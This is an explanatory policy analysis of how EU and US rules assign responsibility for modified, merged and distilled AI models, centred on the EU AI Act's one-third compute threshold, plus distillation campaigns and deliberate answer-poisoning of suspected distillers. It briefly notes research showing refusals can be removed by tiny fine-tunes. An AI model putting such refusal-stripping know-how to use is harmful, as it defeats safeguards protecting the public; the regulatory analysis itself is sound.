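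Anthropic passes technical indicators of distillation campaigns to other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, and warned that other companies' models had the same flaw. The NSA, CISA and FBI want companies to go further and compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over many services can look ordinary on each of them.

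The agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. A legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. If the tactic works as intended, the flaws end up in a student model, whose users had no part in the distillation.

Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax when Lichtenberg wrote in February 2026. Just Security considers criminal charges possible under laws on trade secrets or unauthorized computer access, but hard to enforce against people in China. It recommends escalating economic pressure instead. The Commerce Department would first put the three firms on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. The president would then use emergency powers to stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power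 for training. If nothing changed, the president would block their assets and all dealings with them.

Zhipu's case gives some reason to doubt that the first step would work. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for aiding China's military modernization, and Anthropic was still attributing distillation campaigns to it in the summer of 2026. The later steps would hurt more, but they would also hurt foreign companies that use Chinese models or sell computing to Chinese labs. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised countermeasures, and Just Security describes Chinese limits on exports of critical minerals as the most serious risk.

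## The EU rule that makes a modifier responsible above one third of the original compute

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on one party, the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

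Under the Act, a model can be modified into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission offered an answer in guidelines of July 18, 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### A significant change, measured in compute

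The legal test is whether the modification significantly changes how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission compares this to EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

A small firm would struggle to apply that test, so the guidelines add an indicative criterion. A modifier becomes a provider if

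compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The modifier may not know the second number. According to a European Commission FAQ, the original developer must report its computing resources in the documentation it keeps for the authorities. The separate documentation for companies that build on the model covers its architecture, parameters and types of training data, among other things, but the FAQ does not list compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the original compute and can't estimate it, a fixed fallback applies:

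| Original model | Usual line | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model | One third of its own training compute | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Any other general-purpose model | One third of its own training compute | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The fallback figures come from the compute thresholds for each class of model. For example, the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose at roughly 10^23 FLOP.

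The Commission expects a modification this large to change a model enough that authorities and other companies need new information about it. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of data, which is why the copyright and data-summary duties apply. For systemic-risk models, it adds that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how the modification would change the risk.

The Commission made the line relative because the same training data requires more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would catch people who modify large models sooner than people who make the same change to small ones. This reasoning deals with a model's size but not with how long its developer trained it. When a modifier retrains all the weights of a dense model, the parameter count appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, leaving

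tokens used for the modification > ⅓ × tokens used for the original training

Two of the example models in the guidelines show the effect. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so a modifier reaches the threshold at 1.1 trillion tokens. The other has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need 12 trillion.

### Who counts as the modifier

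The one-third threshold applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. When the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the developer adds, and the developer's duties continue. The preliminary approach of April 2025 would have treated a developer's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, confirms that the final version dropped this rule.

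Fine-tuning through a developer's service is harder to classify, because the customer never holds the weights. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment and say that control of the weights may be an important factor, so a customer who fine-tunes one of OpenAI's closed models through its service may not count as the modifier. The fine-tuned version would then remain part of OpenAI's model, and OpenAI would have to cover it in its continuing risk assessment if the model is in the systemic-risk class. That would be sensible, since OpenAI can test the fine-tuned version and withdraw it.

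Anyone who modifies downloaded weights controls the new weights and is much more clearly the modifier. They become a provider only if they also place the model on the EU market. Uploading the model to a hub as part of a commercial activity can be enough, even if the model is free and the uploader is outside the EU. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights.

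### Duties above the line

Most modifiers who exceed the threshold have light duties. The Commission requires documentation of only the modification, and a copyright policy and data summary that cover only the data used for it. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A modifier who releases the new model under a genuinely free and open-source license is exempt from the documentation and representative duties, but still needs the copyright policy and data summary.

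These duties don't include testing whether the model has become more dangerous, which is required only for models in the systemic-risk class. If the original model was in that class and the modifier exceeds the one-third compute threshold, the Commission presumes that the new model is in it too. The modifier then takes on the full set of safety duties, even if the model has an open-source license. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

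A modifier can argue in its notification that the model does not match the most advanced models. It can't use its safeguards to avoid the classification, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is no risk.

### The numbers for firm B

In the hypothetical chain of models, firm A trained a 70-billion-parameter model with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and firm B fine-tuned all of the model's weights on a billion tokens.

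| | FLOP | Equivalent in fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| B's fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10^20 | 1 billion |
| Fallback line | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion |
| One third of A's compute | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |

B would have to do 5,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach one third of A's compute. The fallback threshold is about one sixtieth of that amount, but B is still far below it.

The difference matters more for a firm that does heavier training. Suppose a company continues A's pre-training on 100 billion tokens of Finnish text, which takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If A has published its token count, the company can work out that it has used only 2% of the compute that would make it a provider. If A has kept the count secret and the company can't estimate it another way, the company is over the fallback line and becomes a provider. The company's duties would therefore depend on what A disclosed,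 even if the resulting model were identical.

The fallback threshold is much less strict for systemic-risk models. If the original model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the fallback is five times lower than one third of the actual compute, but for a model just under 10^25 FLOP, it is almost 100 times lower. This gives modifiers a good reason to choose parent models whose developers publish their compute, but it puts no direct pressure on developers to publish it.

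Even if B exceeded the one-third threshold, it might not have to test for severe risks. A's model is below 10^25 FLOP, so A has no duty under these rules to assess such risks unless the Commission designates it a systemic-risk model. B would take on the same limited set of duties, unless its own training brought the total above 10^25 FLOP. B would need another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training to reach that total, or almost nine trillion tokens.

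### Cursor's coding models

When the Commission published the guidelines, it accepted that few modifications might meet the one-third criterion and called it "primarily forward-looking". Within eight months, one American company had apparently modified a model using much more compute than the criterion requires.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. After users noticed references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's compute and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor first continued the pre-training on mostly code, then used large-scale reinforcement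 learning, as Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

If a quarter of the compute came from the base, Cursor used about three times the original amount, or nine times the one-third threshold. Cursor built its next model, Composer 2.5, on the same saved version of Kimi K2.5. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a chart attributes 85% of the compute to Cursor and 7.5% each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) also gives the 85% figure. Those shares would put Cursor's compute at 5.7 times the original amount and 17 times the threshold.

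These percentages also allow a rough estimate of the total. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so its training took about

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

If that is 7.5% of the total, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Kimi K2.5, counting both of Moonshot's shares, took about 6 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 would then be below the systemic-risk threshold and Composer 2.5 at about four times the threshold, because under the guidelines, developers who start from existing weights should count the compute that produced them. Cursor would owe the full safety duties for systemic-risk models, even though Kimi K2.5 may not be one.

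This estimate could be far off. The percentages don't show which work Cursor counted, and the guidelines exclude some kinds of work, such as evaluations and failed experiments. But the estimate would have to be 17 times too high for Composer 2.5 to fall below the one-third threshold, and four times too high for it to fall below 10^25 FLOP.

Cursor might still argue that Composer is too specialized to be a general-purpose model. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. But they count code as text, and a model that writes almost any software from instructions in ordinary language is less clearly excluded than a transcription tool.

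Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a training platform hosted by a third company, Fireworks AI, under an authorized commercial partnership. Hosting the platform probably does not make Fireworks the provider, because the guidelines give that role to a company that has a model developed on its behalf and puts it on the market, which here would be Cursor.

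### Changes that compute does not measure

Critics can fairly object that compute is a poor measure of risk. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable measure for now, because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It says it will keep looking for alternatives. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

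A modification that uses little compute can still greatly affect a model's safety. Cao and colleagues weakened the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B with roughly one six-millionth of the training text needed to reach the one-third threshold. Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model's missing knowledge of viruses with at most about one eightieth of the compute needed to reach it. Specialized biology models like this one probably fall outside the general-purpose rules, however much compute a modifier uses.

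Changes that add little risk can also exceed the threshold. A firm that trains a model on trillions of tokens to improve its translation might become a provider without making the model more dangerous.

In principle, the legal test is broad enough to cover a short fine-tune that removes safeguards, because it depends on systemic risk and the one-third threshold is only an indication that the test is met. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that factors other than compute could make a change significant. If someone removed a systemic-risk model's refusals by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples, the Commission could argue that they had become its provider.

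That argument is harder to make because the Commission's own FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company could reasonably conclude from this that a short fine-tune carried no provider duties. The Commission would then have to explain why the threshold it had presented as the test was not the only criterion.

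Measuring the change in behavior directly would deal with much of this problem. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes classifying modified models this way. The Commission's research center published the study but said it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The drawback is that B would have to run the tests before it knew whether it had any duties, whereas it can compare its compute with A's in a minute.

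### Responsibility below the line

The rules for general-purpose models regulate only the provider, according to the European Commission's 2026 AI Office FAQ. A modifier who uses 34% of the original compute therefore takes on a provider's duties, while one who uses 32% normally has none under these rules. The second modifier's product may still be subject to the rules for AI systems, meaning products built with AI. Those rules also give duties to other companies, such as importers, distributors and the businesses that use the systems.

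Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for the modified model in the second case. It reads them as implicitly leaving responsibility with the original provider, even for changes that provider didn't make, with a possible exception when the modifier markets the model under its own name. Orrick warns that new data can give a model different biases and risks, so failing to update the documentation could defeat the purpose of the transparency rules.

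This reading would be hard to apply to open-weight models. The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original developer about their changes, so A may never learn that B's model exists. Orrick suggests contract terms requiring modifiers to report their changes, but A can't easily negotiate with everyone who downloads its weights.

The Commission's reasons for the rule suggest a more workable division of responsibility for systemic-risk models. If the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of modifications above one third, this implies that it can often foresee the effects of smaller ones. Its own risk assessment would then have to cover the general danger that people might fine-tune away the refusals, though this wouldn't oblige anyone to test a particular derivative. No such assessment is required for a model like A's, which is below the systemic-risk threshold.

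The guidelines also don't settle whether successive changes add up. Suppose B fine-tunes A's model four times in a year, each time using 10% of the original compute. No single run reaches one third, but together they use 40%. Orrick thinks the runs might count together, because the rules emphasize a model's whole lifecycle and its cumulative compute. It advises modifiers to keep a running total.

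The problem is harder when different firms make the changes. If B modifies A's model using 30% as much compute as A used, and another firm then uses the same amount on B's model, the two modifications together add 60% to A's original compute. Neither firm has passed the one-third threshold alone, and the later firm may not know how much compute B used. It is also unclear whether the later firm should measure its compute against that of A's model or B's.

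The one-third rule can also conflict with the systemic-risk threshold. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, the level above which the Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities. But the modifier has used only 22% of the original compute, so the indicative criterion does not make it the provider. The original developer, whose own model is still below the threshold, has no clear reason to take on the new duties either. The Commission could resolve this by applying the broader legal test, since entering the systemic-risk class looks like a significant change.

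### The rule in 2026

The one-third threshold and its fallback did not change in 2026, although some legal commentary could make readers think they did. *EU AI Act News* (2026), published by the law firm Mayer Brown on July 30, dates the guidelines to both April 28, 2026 and July 18, 2026. The European Commission's publication page gives July 18, 2025, so the July date seems to have the wrong year. The April date may refer to an update of the Commission's web pages. Mayer Brown's account of the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, mentions delays for high-risk systems but no change to this rule.

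The AI Office's FAQ repeats the rule and the fallback with the same numbers. It still calls the criterion forward-looking and says the approach may change, but it leaves open whether successive modifications are added together. According to the FAQ, a developer's own updates never count as new models because it is currently hard to draw a good boundary between changes that matter and changes that don't. The same difficulty applies when somebody else makes the change, but the Commission did draw a boundary for that case.

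The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's weights and the machines that host it for an evaluation. This can include all the access that the provider's own employees have, and can go further. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers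 when those fail, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026).

These powers apply to providers. If the Commission suspected that a widely used fine-tune had lost its safeguards, it would first have to show that the modifier was a provider, and in most cases the amount of compute used would suggest that it wasn't. The Commission could turn to the original developer instead, but a developer that has released its weights can't repair or recall somebody else's copy.

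## Merged and distilled models under the EU's compute rules

The one-third rule suits modifiers who train a model further, because further training takes compute. Merging takes almost none, and a student model gets much of its ability from compute that someone else used to train the teacher. Whether the rules cover merged and distilled models therefore depends on whose compute the Commission counts, which an annex to its guidelines partly specifies.

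### Two meanings of "training compute"

For a general-purpose model outside the systemic-risk class, the European Commission counts only operations that directly contribute to updating the weights. Developers must estimate cumulative compute for a model in that class, or to decide whether a model belongs in it. This generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| What the compute was for | Part of the cumulative total? |
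|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Yes |
| Training weights that the developer merges or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |

A developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten. The Commission leaves public synthetic data out of the count because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

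### C's merge under the one-third rule

In the invented chain of firms, C averages B's model with another fine-tune of A's model. The other fine-tune also used a billion tokens. Here, B's model counts as the original and the other fine-tune as the incoming model. The Commission's guidelines don't explain how to measure "the training compute used for the modification" when the modification is a merge, and at least three readings are possible.

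| Reading: C's modification used | FLOP | Compared with one third of the original compute (2.1 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the arithmetic of merging | 1.4 × 10^11 | 15 trillion times too small |
| The incoming model's fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10^20 | 5,000 times too small |
| The incoming model's whole training history | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3 times the threshold |

The first reading is closest to the words' ordinary meaning, because C used no other compute. It also fits the narrower definition of training compute, which applies here because A's model is below the systemic-risk threshold.

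The whole-history reading, which is adapted from the rule for cumulative compute, would put almost anyone who merged two fine-tunes of the same model over the threshold. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's expectation that few modifications would reach the threshold and that those would use a lot of data. The reading is more plausible if the parent models are in the systemic-risk class, because the cumulative definition then applies and expressly includes the compute behind merged weights. Someone who averaged two such models could then be subject to all the safety duties.

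Counting only the incoming model's fine-tuning comes closest to measuring what the merge added, but the result can depend on which parent counts as the original, even though the averaged model is the same either way. Suppose the other fine-tune had used 40% as much compute as A's original training. If B's model counts as the original, that fine-tune is the modification, and C's merge exceeds the threshold. If the other model does, only B's billion tokens count, and the merge falls far short.

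### Counting the shared parent once or twice

The cumulative total raises a separate problem. The annex tells developers to include the compute that trained the combined weights, but both of C's parent models contain the results of A's training. C could count that training once or twice:

once: 6.3 × 10^24 + 2 × (4.2 × 10^20) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

twice: 2 × (6.3 × 10^24 + 4.2 × 10^20) ≈ 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP

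Only the second total exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. These totals also depend on interpretation, because the annex doesn't specify how to treat a shared parent.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that the compute count for a merged model include the shared base once, plus the compute unique to each fine-tune. They argue that counting every parent in full overstates the merged model's capabilities, because merging usually adds little capability relative to the compute behind the parents. They also warn that rules can discourage useful techniques. Some developers routinely average several saved versions from one training run, and in that case they would count only the extra training between versions.

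Counting the shared parent's compute every time can also produce absurd totals. Suppose someone merges two fine-tunes of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, someone else merges two such merges, and so on. The total doubles each round and passes 10^25 FLOP after seven rounds, even though there has been almost no further training.

Counting it once is therefore the more sensible reading, and the study is decent evidence for it, since the Joint Research Centre (2025) says its experts' work informed the guidelines. But the Commission didn't adopt all of the study's advice. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, whether or not the data is public, while the annex counts it for private data. When a developer builds a new model from several existing ones without merging them into a single set of weights, they would count only the compute of the largest,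 and the annex has no such rule. C therefore can't assume that the Commission accepts the study's method for merges either.

If the Commission counted shared training only once, the same logic would undermine the whole-history reading of the one-third rule. B's model already includes A's training, so a model merged into it would add only the compute from its own fine-tuning.

### How merging escapes the compute rules

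Suppose three firms each fine-tune A's model using 30% as much compute as A used, and another company merges the results. None of the three reaches one third. If only the arithmetic of merging counts, the fourth company used a few hundred billion operations and doesn't reach it either. But the merged model's cumulative total, with A's training counted once, is

6.3 × 10^24 + 3 × (1.89 × 10^24) ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

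The Act would presume that this model poses systemic risk, but the indicative criterion would not make any of the four companies its provider. Counting the incoming models' fine-tuning would solve the problem in this case, because the two incoming models add 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a third of the compute behind the remaining model.

Someone still had to train each fine-tuned model in a merge, but a company can release the merged model without having done the training that the rules measure. This example is extreme, and models trained so heavily in different directions may not merge well.

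C's low-compute merge is more typical. Its parents had so little extra training that the change would not show up under any reasonable way of counting compute. If the merged model loses refusals that both parents had, its cumulative total stays the same. Counting more of the parents' history wouldn't fix this, because the total would be just as high for a merge that kept every safeguard.

C might fall outside the rules even on the strictest reading, since a hobbyist who uploads a free model may not be acting commercially. Responsibility can also move to a company that builds a model into a product in the EU. The Commission treats that company as the model's provider if the model's developer has clearly ruled out its use in the EU. The company knows how people will use the model, but it may know little about the models it was made from.

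### D's student model

Firm D trains a student model on answers from E's closed model. To apply the rules, suppose D starts with a public 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, collects 40 billion tokens of answers from E's model, and trains on the best 4 billion. Suppose also that E's model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token.

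| Stage | FLOP | Part of the student's cumulative total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the public model | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Generating E's answers, including those D discarded | 1.6 × 10^22 | Yes, unless the answers are public |
| Training the student on the answers D kept | 1.9 × 10^20 | Yes |
| Training E's model | 5 × 10^25 | No |

The student's cumulative compute is about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of the systemic-risk threshold. Including the training of E's model would raise that figure to five times the threshold.

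D has clearly modified the public model, whose one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the narrower definition, D used 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold. Even if generating E's answers also counted, D would reach only 7% of the threshold, so it would not become a provider by this test.

D probably has not modified E's model. D never had E's weights, and none of them changed. The guidelines describe changes to an existing model, and a student model that starts from its own weights does not fit that description well. Hacker and Holweg likewise describe distillation as a way to build new foundation models from interactions with an existing one.

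This matters because a student that isn't a modification of its teacher can't inherit the teacher's presumption of systemic risk, however much it learned. Treating D as a modifier of E's model would make no difference under the compute test, since D would have to use more than 80,000 times as much training compute to reach one third of E's.

If D had trained the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, it would have used more than 10^23 FLOP and would probably be the provider of a new general-purpose model, with a provider's basic duties but no duty to test for severe risks. D avoids even these basic duties by starting with somebody else's weights.

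The result could be different if E made the student. A developer's own later work counts as the same model, and the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends. E would therefore have a strong reason to include its own distilled version in its continuing risk assessment, but it has no similar duty for D's student, even if the two students have the same weights.

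Some legal commentary may obscure this difference. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that a smaller model made by distillation counts as general-purpose if the larger one did, because the original model's compute is included. That makes sense for a developer's own smaller versions, but for D's student it conflicts with the annex, which leaves out the teacher's training compute.

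### Why the Commission might leave out the teacher

D usually can't find out how much compute E used. Even if it could, the full amount would be a poor measure of what D gained. A student model trained on 1,000 answers would have the same 5 × 10^25 FLOP added to its total as one trained on 50 million. A developer with a dozen teacher models would have to add up the training compute of all of them, and anyone who trained on web text would have to work out which models had written some of it.

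Erben and colleagues found no reliable way to convert a teacher's compute into a student's improvement. Their example is UltraFeedback, a public dataset made with 17 models, many of them closed models whose developers had not disclosed their compute.

But D's lack of information can't fully explain the rule. The annex requires D to count the compute E used to generate private answers, which D would also struggle to measure because it can't monitor E's hardware and E may not disclose how many parameters its model uses per token. D could also remove this compute from its total by publishing the answers. Publishing them would help researchers see what the student learned, but it wouldn't make the student less capable.

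Erben and colleagues would instead exclude compute used to generate text that other developers could reuse, but include compute for a teacher's work that depends on the student's current state. For example, if E's model scored each new attempt by the student, the compute for that scoring would count.

Because the compute total leaves out the teacher's training, it can seriously understate a student's ability. For example, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student got much of its skill at math from text that a stronger model had written, and that model's training would not count toward the student's total.

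Before the guidelines came out, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) warned in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that developers could use distillation to match a teacher model's abilities while staying below a threshold they would otherwise have crossed. They recommended that regulators account for compute reductions of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model this way.

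One way to apply this would be to multiply the student's total by ten. D's student would then count as 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the systemic-risk threshold, but a student trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would exceed it. D could make this adjustment without knowing anything about E's training. However, applying the full factor to every student would greatly exaggerate the effect of a small set of answers.

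### Classification by capability or by the Commission's decision

Compute only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A model also belongs in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, however little compute its developer used. In principle, a merged or distilled model could qualify this way.

The test is demanding because the standard rises as the best models improve, and student models usually perform worse than their teachers. It may also be hard to apply, since the Commission had not yet specified the technical methods for measuring such capabilities when it issued the guidelines. Unless the Commission adds further criteria, developers must notify it only when they reach one of the compute thresholds. A developer with an unusually capable student model could therefore be subject to safety duties without having to notify the Commission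 that the model exists.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The safety duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, which can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Erben and colleagues see designation as a reason the compute threshold doesn't have to catch every risky model. Designation suits a powerful, widely used student model better than C's merge. A merge that has only lost its refusals may be no more capable than hundreds of other models, so the Commission might struggle to show that it is equivalent to the best models.

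The Commission also has to learn about a model before it can designate it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the scientific panel now has a chair and vice-chair, but the enforcement news in the same issue is that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both original developers, about safety incidents.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest classifying modified models by their behavior instead of compute, comparing each with its original on either overall capabilities or answers to individual questions. This could work for merges as well as fine-tunes, though evaluators would have to choose which parent to compare a merge with. They would also have to decide how large a change makes a new model, which Pacchiardi and colleagues say can't be done objectively.

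Under the most natural readings of the compute rule, neither C nor D is a provider, so even finding that C's merge or D's student poses systemic risk would not settle who must act on it. The Commission would have to rely on the broader legal test of a significant change.

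## How United States laws and bills treat derivative models

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. All three place their duties on whoever trained the model. None of them states plainly when someone who modifies a model takes on those duties.

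### SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning

California's legislature had a clearer rule in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required developers of very large models to assess them for catastrophic risks before release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyzes the bill as it stood in June of that year. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing to train, and it used compute to decide who was responsible after someone fine-tuned one:

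- A modifier who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP had made a new covered model and became its developer, with all of a developer's duties.
- A modifier who used less had made a "covered model derivative", and the original developer kept certain duties for it.

Derivatives also included unmodified copies and copies that someone had changed without fine-tuning, for example by removing safeguards. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to more data. Merging uses no data, so a merged model would probably have been a derivative too.

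The original developer had to be able to shut down the derivatives it controlled, but not other people's copies of weights it had released. Before release, it also had to take reasonable steps to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing mass casualties or comparable harm. The committee's summary does not limit this duty to derivatives under the developer's control, so the developer of an open-weight model would have had to consider how easily other people could remove the model's refusals.

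The fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the compute used to train the smallest covered model, close to the EU's one third. But the threshold was a fixed amount of compute, so for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP it was only 3% of the original training compute. A new state agency would have reset the threshold from 2027.

Under this scheme, every fine-tune of a covered model would have had a developer responsible for it. But an original developer would have had duties for changes it could not see or stop, made by people it had never dealt with.

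### Two readings of SB 53

California's current law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has no separate category for derivatives. Whether it covers someone who modifies a model depends on two definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. The compute counted for a frontier model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is someone who trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold.

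Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with 10^21 FLOP. There are two ways to apply the definitions.

If the law counts the original run's compute toward the new model's total, the company is a frontier developer, because it trained the new model and the original run alone exceeds the threshold. The phrase "preceding foundation model" does not require the same developer to have made both models.

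If the law is read to count only the compute a company used itself, the company is not a frontier developer, because it used only 10^21 FLOP and somebody else used the rest. The sentence about later modifications then has the narrower purpose of stopping a developer from avoiding the law by splitting its training into several smaller runs.

The reading that counts only a modifier's own compute seems stronger. If the compute used to train the original model also counted, anyone who trained a frontier model would qualify, and the words about what "the person has used" would be redundant, whereas courts usually try to give every phrase some effect. Counting the original compute would also make a hobbyist who fine-tuned a frontier model on a thousand examples a frontier developer, which is an odd result for a law about the largest AI companies.

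Law firms have advised on the same question in New York, which copied California's definition of a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) tells companies to check whether their own current or planned training exceeds the threshold, which fits the reading that only a company's own compute counts. It also says companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) is more cautious and advises any company that fine-tunes or retrains a frontier model to assess whether the law covers it.

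Reading the threshold to count only a developer's own compute leaves a gap like the one in the EU rule. Two companies' combined training can exceed 10^26 FLOP when neither has used that much alone, so the result may be a frontier model even though neither company qualifies as a frontier developer.

Even the inherited-compute reading would require little additional safety testing. According to Cooley, every frontier developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model, covering details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Only large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A small developer that modified a model would have to publish the report but would not have to test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

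Under either reading, a large developer that releases weights should address foreseeable modifications in its framework. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risks from deployment. The law doesn't, however, require the developer to test any particular derivative.

SB 53 also limits the argument that a model adds no risk because the same help is available elsewhere. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". So a developer can't use this exclusion just because another company's open-weight model gives the same answers.

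### New York's short-lived distillation clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, briefly included a rule about distillation. The bill text from the New York State Senate defines a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covers models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The second covers any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to one of those models, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

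This rule addressed the problem that a student's training compute can greatly understate its abilities, but it would still have missed most students. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate defines knowledge distillation as a supervised technique that uses a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities. Under that definition, a student as large as its teacher would not count, nor would a student whose teacher only graded its attempts during reinforcement learning. A student of a student would also not count, unless its own training was large enough, because the teacher itself had to meet the 10^26 definition.

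The $5 million minimum was also high compared with the cost of distillation. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the 5,000 GPU-hours used to produce the data for DeepSeek's R1 students would cost $10,000, before the cost of training the students. The clause is unclear about whether a student's cost includes the original training of the open-weight model it started from.

The law did not necessarily cover a developer whose student model counted as a frontier model. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A firm that only distilled models would have needed about twenty students at just over $5 million each to reach that total. The clause was therefore most likely to affect large AI companies that distilled their own biggest models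 into smaller ones, and those companies could at least compare the student with the teacher.

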